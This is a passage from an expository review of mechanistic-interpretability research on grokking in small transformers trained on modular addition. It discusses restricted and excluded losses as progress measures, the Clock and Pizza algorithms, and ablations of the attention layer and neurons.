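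Keeping only the key frequencies raises the subtraction loss from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.714, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 49% for the correct answer. This loss is well below chance level, but the network no longer subtracts reliably. Subtraction needs the residual, which harms performance on addition. On its own, the residual gives a loss of 21.79, far worse than chance, yet adding it to the key frequencies lowers the loss from 0.714 to 5 × 10⁻⁶. A component that looks like noise in isolation can still correct errors in another component.

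Furuta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction networks hold useful information at all frequencies and even in the residual. They also found frequencies outside the key set whose deletion makes the loss worse, which they call dependent frequencies. They found none in the addition networks. The dependent frequencies are the weaker of the two findings because a rise in loss of only 10⁻⁹, less than 1% of the unedited loss, was enough to count a frequency as dependent.

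The 0.714 is a large effect, but its interpretation depends on which components the researchers kept. The averaging argument also applies to subtraction, with pairs grouped by their difference, so keeping all the waves in a − b plus the constants cannot raise the loss over the full table. But keeping the key and other frequencies together gave a loss of 0.558. The frequency part of the split therefore cannot have been exactly those waves and constants, unless the loss on unseen pairs was already far above the reported training loss of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. If the split omitted the constants, for instance, some of the apparent dependence on the residual could be dependence on the constants.

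The subtraction result shows that a trained network can fail the restricted test. It is less certain that the subtraction networks use a different algorithm. An ablation that kept only the waves in a − b and the constants, with the loss measured on all pairs, would help settle this.

### Dropout, second layers and weaker fits

Nanda and colleagues also looked for the algorithm in networks with other designs and training settings. Their main evidence there was the share of the variation in the logits reproduced by a fitted sum of weighted cosines, one per key frequency. This share is 95% for the main network.

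| Network | Runs | Key frequencies | Share of logit variation explained | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95–98.5% | 1.7–3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| P = 53, stronger weight decay | 5 | 3–4 | 88–98% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Trained on 70% of pairs | 1 | 3 | 99% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Trained on 80% of pairs | 1 | 2 | 64% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84–92% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.065 |
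| Dropout, half of neurons | 3 | 5–7 | 86–89% | below 10⁻⁸ twice, 0.020 once |
| Dropout, a fifth of neurons | 3 | 8–9 | 71–74% | 0.20–0.45 |

Changing the modulus to 109 makes no visible difference. The fit is weaker for two-layer networks and, apart from the 80% run, weakest for networks trained with light dropout. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the light-dropout networks are worse at the task, perhaps because they needed more training. Dropout also encourages a network to store the same information in several places. The dropout networks' weights are not concentrated on a few frequencies, so picking the key ones takes more judgement.

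A poor fit does not imply that restricted loss would be high. The share of variation counts every feature of the logits, including those that don't affect the answer. For example, adding the same number to all 113 logits on some pairs increases the variation but doesn't change the softmax output. This may be why a worse fit does not always come with a higher loss in the table. The network trained on 80% of pairs has a fit of only 64%, but its test loss is close to that of the main network. Two of the three heavy-dropout networks fit less well than the main network, but their loss is at least 20 times lower.

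Sager and colleagues found the same separation in their small networks. The cosine form explained only 57% of the variation in the logits of networks trained with the ordinary rule and 42% for those trained with the modified rule. Yet when they fitted it on the training pairs and used it in place of the network, it classified every unseen pair correctly for both rules and all five seeds. The correct answer led by 6.1 to 6.8 on average.

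The unexplained part of the logits had a correlation of 0.235 across networks that differed only in their starting weights. A second algorithm shared by all the networks should have produced a higher correlation, so most of the unexplained part is probably specific to each network.

For two-layer and dropout networks, the fits suggest that the Fourier algorithm is present but don't show how much else the logits contain. Deleting the rest would be a more direct test, but Nanda and colleagues give no restricted losses for these networks.

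## Following the two losses through training, 2023

Ablating a finished network shows which frequencies it relies on, but not when it began to rely on them. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated both edits on copies of the main network saved during training. They wanted to know what happens in the thousands of epochs after the network fits the training pairs but before it can answer unseen ones, when training and test loss barely change.

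### From checkpoints to curves

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training, and it can be run as a complete network. Balcells had one for every 100 epochs. For each checkpoint, the experimenter runs all 12,769 pairs, edits the logits as in the finished network, and records one restricted loss and one excluded loss. The edits use the same five key frequencies at epoch 500 as at epoch 40,000, whether or not the network uses them yet.

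At each checkpoint, excluded loss measures how much the network's answers on the training pairs depend on the five frequencies, and restricted loss measures how well the network performs with only those frequencies. Restricted loss can fall while the intact network's answers don't improve, because keeping only the five frequencies removes whatever was interfering with them.

Nanda and colleagues call both losses progress measures, a term that *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced for metrics that improve smoothly and precede a sudden change in behaviour. They add that a progress measure should be causally linked to the sudden change. According to Nanda and colleagues, Barak and colleagues proved that training would amplify a certain mechanism and then defined a measure heuristically. Nanda and colleagues instead took a trained network apart and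 derived their measures from what they found.

"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" also tracks two other quantities. The first is the sum of squared weights, or weight norm, which weight decay reduces. The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which here measures how unevenly a weight matrix's size is spread over the Fourier waves. It is 0 when every wave has the same size and approaches 1 when a few waves have nearly all of it. Five equally large frequencies out of 56, with the rest at zero, would give 0.91. In finished networks trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs, the coefficient was 0.62 to 0.80 for the embedding and 0.77 to 0.91 for the neuron-to-logit map W_L.

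### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues put the phase boundaries at epochs 1,400 and 9,400, and the end of the last phase at epoch 14,000. The figures for training loss, test loss and weight norm come from Balcells.

| Quantity | Memorisation (0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls below 10⁻⁶ | Flat | Stays very low |
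| Test loss | High, slightly worse | Flat and high | Falls suddenly, below 10⁻⁶ by the end |
| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Weight norm | Reaches about 3.5 times its later level | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |
| Gini coefficient | Nearly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls because the network fits its training pairs without the five frequencies. Restricted loss, which keeps only those frequencies, stays high because they carry little useful signal.

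Excluded loss then rises for 8,000 epochs while training loss stays flat. Nanda and colleagues interpret this as a gradual change from memorised answers to the Fourier algorithm. They suspect that weight decay drives it, because the weight norm falls over the same period. Memorising more pairs takes more weight, whereas the Fourier algorithm needs the same amount however many pairs there are. Once training loss has levelled off, weight decay still favours producing the same logits with less weight. A slightly stronger Fourier circuit raises the correct logits on all the training pairs at once, so weight decay can reduce the memorisation without raising the loss. The paper presents this explanation as speculation and describes the evidence as "only suggestive".

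The smooth rise in excluded loss is better evidence against Millidge's (2022) suggestion that a network groks by moving at random among the weight settings that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. If so, excluded loss should have stayed low until shortly before test accuracy jumped, but it started to rise about 8,000 epochs before the jump.

### Why a rising loss counts as progress

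A simple model helps explain how the curves are related. Suppose that on every training pair the correct answer's logit is 20 higher than each wrong answer's, which gives a training loss of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Memorisation produces this whole lead at first, and the Fourier circuit then produces a growing share of it while the total stays at 20. Memorisation also adds random noise to the logits of unseen pairs. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 at first and shrinks in proportion to memorisation's share of the lead. For simplicity, suppose also that the circuit gives the correct answer the same lead over every wrong one, and that the memorised part has no component at the key frequencies.

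| Circuit's share of the lead | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.73 | 1% |
| 1/4 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 | 4% |
| 1/2 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 31% |
| 3/4 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.56 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% |
| All | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.73 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |

Excluded loss rises because exclusion leaves only the memorised part of the correct answer's lead over the other answers, and that part is shrinking. The intact network answers its training pairs as well as before, but it now relies on the Fourier mechanism, which exclusion removes. Unlike memorised answers, that mechanism also works on pairs outside the training set.

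The model also shows why test accuracy can jump so late. At the halfway point, the circuit alone would answer every pair correctly, with a loss of 0.005, but the intact network gets only about 31% of unseen pairs right. The circuit's lead is only 10, while the largest of 112 random numbers with a standard deviation of 5 is typically near 13. At three-quarters, the lead is 15 and the largest random number is about 6. Accuracy rises from 31% to nearly 100% between these points, even though the circuit and the memorised part keep changing at the same steady rate.

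The sizes here are only illustrative, and memorised logits on unseen pairs need not be random, but Nanda and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the jump. Once the circuit can solve the task with less weight than memorisation needs, weight decay favours removing the memorised answers. On this account, test loss falls suddenly mostly because what remained of memorisation stops interfering with the answers on unseen pairs, which is why the improvement comes in the cleanup phase.

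Balcells measured the interference as the ratio of test loss to restricted loss. The ratio was 10,000 to 100,000 during the jump, then settled at around 230, so a little interference remained after cleanup.

### The same curves in other networks

The four networks that differ from the main one only in their random starting weights went through the same phases, and Nanda and colleagues' plots of restricted loss and the Gini coefficients had much the same shape for each. All five networks finished memorising the 3,830 training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. Starting weights seem to affect how long a network takes to build the circuit much more than how long it takes to memorise the pairs.

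In the main run, Nanda and colleagues also plotted accuracy with only the key frequencies kept. This restricted accuracy improves before the intact network's accuracy on unseen pairs does. They interpret the gap as a period in which the network has learned to generalise but has not yet removed the noise. They also excluded each key frequency separately, and the resulting curves showed the same gradual shift from memorising to generalising. Balcells found that the excluded losses for the five individual frequencies start to rise at about epoch 1,400, almost as soon as memorisation ends.

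Training was messier in a two-layer transformer because the runs contain slingshots, sudden disturbances in the loss that Nanda and colleagues attribute to how the optimiser handles gradients of very different sizes. They show excluded loss for only one two-layer run, where it still rose fairly smoothly before the network generalised.

Nanda and colleagues also trained the one-layer network without weight decay. It never generalised, and its excluded loss never rose. They conclude that it did not form the circuit at all, which would rule out a complete circuit hidden under the memorised answers. That conclusion depends on which frequencies they excluded. They normally choose the frequencies from W_L, and it is unclear which ones this method would pick in a network that never settles on a few. Excluded loss would also stay low if the network had begun to use other frequencies, or many weak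 ones. The result comes from a single run.

The networks generalised sooner with stronger weight decay. They took about 20,000 epochs with a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 with 1, and about 3,000 with 3. Nanda and colleagues print the times for 0.3 and 3 the other way round, but their description and the caption to their plots both have weaker decay leading to slower generalisation. The result fits the idea that weight decay drives the change to generalisation, but it doesn't show whether decay matters more for building the circuit or for removing the memorised answers.

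Balcells found that restricted loss on the training pairs matches restricted loss on all pairs. The match holds at every checkpoint, even where training loss and test loss differ by many orders of magnitude. Since the definition of restricted loss nearly guarantees the match, it cannot help show when the circuit formed.

### How well the curves date the circuit

Nanda and colleagues claim that the circuit forms "well before" grokking. They place the phase boundaries where curves bend and give no exact threshold, so readers may place them slightly differently. Balcells puts the fall in test loss between epochs 9,000 and 15,000, compared with 9,400 and 14,000 in the original. These differences hardly matter when circuit formation lasts 8,000 epochs. It matters more whether the circuit is finished when that phase ends.

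Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, and its curve bends when the jump begins. Because restriction has already removed nearly all the memorised interference, the continued fall suggests that the circuit's own signal is still improving. If test loss was still between 1 and 10 when it was 10,000 to 100,000 times as high as restricted loss, then restricted loss was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. At that level, the correct answer leads each wrong answer by roughly 12 to 16 logits, compared with about 25 in the finished network.

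Other parts of the network also finish late. Balcells tracked these at the same checkpoints:

- The attention heads pay equal attention to a and b, on average, only from about epoch 9,000 to 10,000. Addition treats a and b alike, so this is a natural feature of a finished adder.
- Most neurons narrow their response to a single key frequency during the fall in test loss.
- In the embedding, all five key frequencies are visible by epoch 7,000 and are major peaks by epoch 9,000, but the embedding settles only at about epoch 18,000, well after cleanup ends.

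By epoch 9,400, the network had a circuit that could add if nothing interfered with it. The circuit kept improving while the interference disappeared, so the phases were less distinct than one would expect from their names.

The start of circuit formation is also uncertain. Balcells could see two of the five key frequencies as small peaks in the embedding by epoch 200, long before excluded loss began to rise. Excluded loss stays small while the circuit is weak. In the simple model above, it is still only 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ when the circuit supplies a quarter of the lead. That is a 150-fold increase, which is visible on a logarithmic axis but not on a linear one. The choice of axis can therefore change when the circuit appears to start forming.

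### Logit scale and pooled signals

Larger logits alone can lower the loss. In the simple model, doubling a lead of 10 logits to 20 cuts the loss from 0.005 to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ without changing any answers. Restricted loss could therefore fall by orders of magnitude only because an existing pattern grew larger. Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as the "gradual amplification" of structured mechanisms. When they fitted the five cosines cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits at each checkpoint, the coefficients grew over training.

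Logit scale is a smaller problem for excluded loss during circuit formation. If every logit had shrunk, training loss would have risen along with excluded loss, but training loss stayed flat.

Two measurements that don't depend on scale can supplement restricted loss. The first is restricted accuracy. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so accuracy stays the same. But accuracy has the opposite defect from the loss. It reaches 100% as soon as the correct answer leads by any margin, so it may date the circuit too early. The second measurement, which Balcells computed, is the share of the variation in the logits that lies along the ten sum directions. This share ends close to 100%. The corresponding share for the neurons rises later and ends at only 10% to 20%.

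According to Balcells, Nanda conjectures that this order arises because circuits develop backwards from the output. The map from neurons to logits can learn to pick out whatever is useful in random neurons, but neurons get hardly any useful training signal through a random map. The conjecture is plausible, though these curves don't test it directly. It gives another reason to doubt that a single date can mark the formation of the whole circuit.

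Restricted loss has another problem even when scale is not an issue. The edit combines the network's logits from all 12,769 pairs, so it can recover a signal too weak to affect any one answer. Keeping ten dimensions out of 12,769 reduces independent random noise by a factor of about 36, from a standard deviation of 10 to 0.28. A circuit that led by only 2 logits under such noise would have almost no influence on the network's answers, yet it would stand out after restriction. The network can't do this averaging because it processes each pair separately. A low restricted loss during circuit formation therefore shows that the signal exists and that someone who knows where to look can extract it, but not that the network could already use it.

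### Hindsight and prediction

Nanda and colleagues describe progress measures as metrics "that can be computed during training", but restricted and excluded loss can be computed only after training, because they depend on the finished network's key frequencies.

The key frequencies are chosen from the final network, so the curves track the approach to that network's circuit and no other. If the network at epoch 4,000 relied partly on a frequency that it later dropped, restricted loss would discard that frequency and understate how well the network could generalise. Excluded loss would keep it and understate how far the network had moved away from memorisation. Something like this could have happened in the main run, because its embedding contains an unused frequency, 31. Taking the largest loss over all 56 single-frequency exclusions avoids having to choose a set of frequencies, but it can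 miss a circuit spread over many of them.

The other two quantities, the Gini coefficient and weight norm, can be computed without knowing the key frequencies. The Gini coefficient requires knowing only that Fourier waves are the right basis, but it rises sharply during cleanup, when test loss is already falling, so it gives little warning of that fall. Weight norm starts to fall early and requires no knowledge of the algorithm. But a falling norm could accompany many kinds of simplification, so it doesn't identify a Fourier circuit by itself.

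The causal condition is harder to check than the timing. The ablations show that the answers at a given checkpoint depend on the output at the key frequencies, but they don't show that the earlier growth of the circuit causes the later jump. Removing weight decay removed both the growth and the jump, as one would expect if the circuit causes the jump, but also if weight decay promotes each separately. A more direct experiment would be to block or speed up the circuit's formation and check whether the timing of the jump changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on a different circuit. Researchers built into the architecture part of the mechanism that lets language models continue repeated sequences, and larger models then acquired the related ability earlier in training.

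Even with the frequencies known, the curves don't predict when the network will generalise. In the main run, 8,000 epochs passed between the first rise in excluded loss and the start of the jump, and the interval differed for other starting weights. Nanda and colleagues write that they "lack a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict when the transition will happen, and they leave that to future work. Three years later, Barez and colleagues found the same limitation across the field. In nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behaviour, researchers had analysed the completed mechanism first and then gone back to apply the measure to saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that early-warning signals need testing on outcomes not yet observed before anyone can consider them reliable.

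## The same frequencies from a different computation: Clock and Pizza, 2023

Restricted and excluded loss cannot distinguish between two computations that produce the same logits, because the experimenter edits only the logits. This is true both at checkpoints and in finished networks.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain why this matters for claims about mechanisms. Researchers learn how a system produces a result by altering its parts and observing what changes further along. Altering the result itself leaves its causes unchanged, and the logits are the network's last result before the softmax. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, one reader's notes on the 2023 paper, makes a similar point about the neuron-to-logit map W_L. Analysing that map shows that a + b is present by the end of the network, which its accuracy already implied, but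 not how the network computed it.

### Which steps the losses reach

| Step of the Fourier algorithm | What the two losses show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding places a and b on circles | Nothing directly | Whether the embedding contains circles, and at which frequencies |
| The network multiplies terms in a by terms in b | The logits contain waves in a + b, so some non-linear step combined a and b | Whether that step was multiplication |
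| Attention and the MLP do the multiplying | Nothing | How much each layer contributes |
| Each frequency has its own parallel computation | Each frequency contributes separately to the logits | Whether separate neurons and heads handle them |
| W_L scores each answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)) | The key-frequency part of the logits ranks the correct c first | Whether W_L does this, and how closely the scores follow the cosine |
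| The scores from all frequencies add up | The five frequencies are enough together, and deleting any one raises the loss | Little |

The fourth row is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the Fourier transform splits any table of logits into separate frequencies. An experimenter can therefore delete frequency 14 without disturbing frequency 35, even if the same neurons produced both.

The main network's embedding has a sixth frequency, 31. When Nanda and colleagues deleted it from the logits, the loss did not rise, so the output does not need waves at that frequency. This test does not rule out that the network needs them earlier, because a ReLU neuron can take in a wave at one frequency and put out waves at others.

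### Two ways to add on a circle

An algorithm other than Fourier multiplication can also produce waves in a + b at a few frequencies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found it in networks much like the one Nanda and colleagues studied. They call this algorithm the Pizza and Fourier multiplication the Clock.

Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees, and these add to 120 degrees, which is the position of 4. The Pizza instead finds the midpoint between the two inputs. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half of 4. Finding a midpoint takes only addition and scaling, so the Pizza doesn't need to multiply a by b.

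However, pairs with the same sum can have midpoints in opposite directions. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4 on a clock face, but their midpoint lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. The answer 4 therefore corresponds to a line through the centre, and the network has to treat both ends alike. It can do this with absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction.

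In symbols, the midpoint for one frequency is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

Here the angle is half what the network needs. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| always stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t, so taking absolute values doubles the angle and removes the ambiguity. Trained networks use a more complicated version. In one network without attention that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 neurons worked on a single circle.

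The Pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance is 1 when a and b are equal and close to 0 when they are nearly opposite on the circle, so the Pizza gives some pairs a much weaker signal than others with the same sum.

### Telling a Clock from a Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, with 80% of the pairs as training data. One version had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed all attention weights at the same constant, so the attention layer could add vectors but not multiply them.

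With the embedding reduced to a single circle, the accuracy of the constant-attention network fell to zero at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza predicts, while the accuracy of the ordinary network did not depend on a − b. For the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%.

To sort networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding vectors of a and b:

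s = average over (a, b, c) of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b).

Here Q is the logit of answer c, E_a and E_b are the two embedding vectors, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. The Pizza first adds the two vectors, so the same small change to either has the same effect, and s is 1. In an ideal Clock, the similarity for one frequency is cos(w(a−b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33, so the ordinary network differed noticeably from an ideal Clock.

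Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza, the correct logit depends only on the difference, so the result is 0. Values near 1 mean that the difference explains almost none of the variation. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat a low value as decisive evidence of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

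They also trained networks between these two extremes by mixing ordinary and constant attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizzas to Clocks. Wider networks needed a larger share to become Clocks. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, they got a Pizza even with fully ordinary attention, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. The main network of 2023 has ordinary attention and a width of 128, which puts it on the Clock side.

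Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the main comparisons leave out the rest. Some of the excluded networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

Zhong and colleagues did not compute restricted or excluded loss for a Pizza network. In their closest experiment, they reduced the embedding to a single circle, so they edited the start of the computation rather than the logits at the end.

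### Both tests on an ideal Pizza network

The formula for the Pizza's score is simple enough that we can work out what the two losses would have been. The calculation below is our own and is for an ideal Pizza network, not a trained one.

Restriction replaces the logits of each pair with an average over all pairs that share its sum, apart from the frequencies outside the key set, where an ideal Pizza has no sum directions. Among the 113 pairs with a given sum, the difference a − b takes every value once. The factor cos(w(a+b−c)) is the same for all of them, and the average of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is 0.637, or about 2/π. Restriction therefore leaves

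0.637 cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock's score on a smaller scale. The variation with a − b, by which Zhong and colleagues recognise a Pizza, is exactly what restriction deletes.

Exclusion leaves the other part:

(|cos(w(a−b)/2)| − 0.637) cos(w(a+b−c)).

The weight in brackets is negative for about 44% of pairs. On those pairs, the frequency now gives the correct answer its lowest score instead of its highest.

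The table shows how a Pizza network would score two answers to 60 + 70 if it used the main network's five frequencies with equal strength. It gives each frequency's contribution to the score for 17, the correct answer, then the total scores for 17 and for 33, a wrong answer.

| | Unedited | After restriction | After exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 0.731 | 0.637 | 0.095 |
| k = 35 | 0.954 | 0.637 | 0.317 |
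| k = 41 | 0.392 | 0.637 | −0.244 |
| k = 42 | 0.630 | 0.637 | −0.007 |
| k = 52 | 0.314 | 0.637 | −0.322 |
| Total for 17 | 3.02 | 3.18 | −0.16 |
| Total for 33 | 2.17 | 1.65 | 0.52 |

Restriction widens the lead of 17 over 33 from 0.85 to 1.53, and exclusion puts 33 ahead.

The same holds for the losses as a whole, however strong the frequencies are. Averaging over pairs with the same sum cannot raise the loss over the full table, so an ideal Pizza's restricted loss is at most its unedited loss. Exclusion removes the network's only sum directions, so the loss over the full table cannot be below the chance level of 4.73. If the network's logits were as large as the main network's, the leftover scores would have a standard deviation of about 5, the loss would be well above chance, and the network would pass both tests as convincingly as a Clock.

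The choice between 10, 20 and 40 components makes no difference here. About 81% of the variation in an ideal Pizza's logits lies in the sum directions of the key frequencies. Another 18% consists of linear terms at twice each key frequency, and the last 1% mixes different frequencies of a and b. These last two parts lie outside the components of the key frequencies unless one key frequency is double another, and none is in the main network.

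After exclusion, a Pizza model still gives the correct answer the highest logit when a equals b, because every weight is 1 − 0.637 = 0.363. An ideal Clock model then gives all 113 answers equal logits on every pair. Sorting the excluded losses by a − b could therefore distinguish the two, but a single average over the training pairs hides the difference.

Restricted loss also can't distinguish Clock from Pizza during training. Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, and it gradually disappeared. Restricted loss could fall smoothly through such a change because the sum directions look the same before and after.

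### A possible role for the sixth frequency

Pairs of nearly opposite numbers are the Pizza's weak point, and Zhong and colleagues found that their networks partly compensate for it. Next to each main circle in the embedding was a second circle at twice the frequency. Numbers that are opposite on the main circle land on the same point of the doubled one, which gives those pairs a strong signal. The doubled circle's contribution to the score is

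−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is largest for the correct answer when a and b are opposite.

The doubled circles contributed little to accuracy in the finished constant-attention network. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the three doubled ones alone gave 16.7%. Doubled circles mattered somewhat more earlier in training. After 600 epochs of a similar run, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that doubled circles form early to compensate for weaknesses in the main ones, and that weight decay then reduces their effect on the predictions, though they remain visible in the embedding.

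This resembles the unused frequency 31 in the main network. Doubling the key frequency 41 gives 82, which is the same as frequency 31 on whole numbers modulo 113. The match could be a coincidence, because the doubles of the five key frequencies are 5 of the 51 remaining frequencies, and an extra frequency chosen at random would match one of them about 10% of the time. However, the two attention heads that Nanda and colleagues identify as multipliers work at 35 and 52, not at 41, which supports the idea that frequency 31 comes from doubling 41.

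If frequency 31 plays this part, W_L and the losses would probably not show it. A doubled circle still scores the answers with waves at the main frequency, so W_L would show only 41. The doubled circle's contribution to the logits has the same form as the linear terms that a Pizza at 41 produces, but the opposite sign, so the two would tend to cancel. Deleting frequency 31 from the logits would remove only what is left after they cancel. Deleting it from the embedding would be a better test.

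### What the logits say against a Pizza

Besides measuring the two losses, Nanda and colleagues analysed the weights, neurons and attention heads, and replaced parts of the network with the waves that the algorithm predicts. Later researchers have also used interchange interventions, which swap internal values between runs.

Some of their evidence from the finished network counts directly against a plain Pizza. They measured the ten signals that W_L reads from the neurons, one cosine and one sine for each key frequency, and fitted each with a single wave in a + b. These waves explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the main network's signals, and 93% to 99% in the four networks with other starting weights. An ideal Pizza would give 81%, because the rest of the variation depends on a − b.

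A doubled circle weakens this argument for frequency 41. If it cancelled the largest part of the dependence on a − b, a single wave would explain about 99% of a Pizza's signal, and both signals at 41 reach 97%. The main network's embedding has only one extra frequency, so the other four frequencies have no doubled circle, and a plain Pizza is unlikely at any of them.

The fits restrict the form of the output more tightly than the losses do, but they don't show that attention multiplied the terms. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks without attention, and those that received the two embedding vectors side by side generally had very high distance irrelevance, as Clocks do. But these networks were less likely to have circular embeddings, so they are not simply Clocks implemented without attention.

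### Whether trained networks use the Clock

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the two algorithms are separate. The paper groups the MLP's neurons by frequency and examines the inputs each group receives from the attention layer, over all pairs of numbers modulo 59. These inputs would form a circle, with one point for each sum, if attention had already added the angles, and would fill a disc if it had only averaged the two numbers.

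Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in both kinds of network, including the Clock and Pizza examples that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each case. They also trained hundreds of networks and found that in most neurons, the wave in a and the wave in b had nearly the same phase, which produces a disc. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

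Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. It rests on a theorem that assumes each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b. This assumption excludes products of the two, so the theorem can't show whether attention produces such products. They support the assumption with good fits to trained neurons, but they report in an appendix that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also receive a wave in a + b. They describe the attention layer as a weak non-linearity, which suggests that it does some of the multiplying.

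Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed both of the 2023 measures. For gradient symmetricity, they used all 59³ combinations of a, b and c, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Neither measure always separated networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention. The two groups overlapped heavily on distance irrelevance but differed more clearly on gradient symmetricity, so the type of attention affects the computation but doesn't divide networks into two distinct classes.

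It is unclear how far this applies to the main network of 2023, which had a larger modulus, was trained on a smaller share of the pairs and was regularised much more strongly. If its neurons also receive something close to a disc, the MLP does most of the combining of a and b, even though the network's logits follow the Clock's formula closely.

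## Testing the intermediate steps directly, 2023 to 2026

Edits to the logits cannot show whether attention or the MLP combines the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues also edited components inside the main network, either replacing them with the simple functions that the Fourier algorithm predicts or deleting them, and measured the loss again.

| Edit to the main network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
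| Replace the attention softmax with a straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with single-frequency polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the sum-direction terms of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that W_L reads from the neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Delete the skip connection around the MLP | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the skip connection around attention | 19.1 |
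| Delete the attention heads | 24.3 |

Deleting the MLP's skip connection nearly quadruples the loss, but Nanda and colleagues treat the increase as negligible because the starting loss is so small. By that standard, the first five results under the unedited loss differ mainly in whether the loss is near 10⁻⁷ or above chance. The last two rows show that the network needs its attention layer but not what the layer does, since the network would need it just as much if it only averaged the two numbers.

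### The attention layer

The position of "=" pays almost no attention to itself, between 0.1% and 0.4% on average. Each head therefore splits its attention between a and b, and the softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve in the difference between two scores. A straight line fits that curve well, explaining 97.5% of the variance. With the straight line in place, a head's weight on a is ½ + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave at a single frequency, and its output is

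½(V(a) + V(b)) + (g(a) − g(b))(V(a) − V(b)).

Here V(a) is the vector that the head carries over from the position of a. The first term is an average. The second multiplies a factor that depends on a by one that depends on b, as the algorithm requires.

Only two of the four heads multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two attend at frequency 42, with nearly the same V but opposite g, so their products cancel and leave V(a) + V(b). Nanda and colleagues conclude that this pair only amplifies the embedding. If that is right, attention multiplies at two of the five key frequencies at most, and the MLP has to supply the products at the other three, 14, 41 and 42.

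The straight line lowered the loss slightly, so the network does not need the curvature of the softmax. It may still need the products, which the straight line leaves in place. Fixing every attention weight at one half would remove the products and directly test whether the network needs them.

### The neurons

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a constant and the eight terms of one key frequency explain more than 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing the activations of each of these neurons with its fitted polynomial raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Each polynomial has nine coefficients and replaces 12,769 activations.

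The polynomials include products of waves in a and waves in b, but a neuron can produce those without receiving any. The ARENA course offers a sketch of why, which Balcells repeats with some reluctance, since the course itself admits that the argument is loose. It can be made exact for a neuron that receives one wave in a plus the same wave in b, with no constant:

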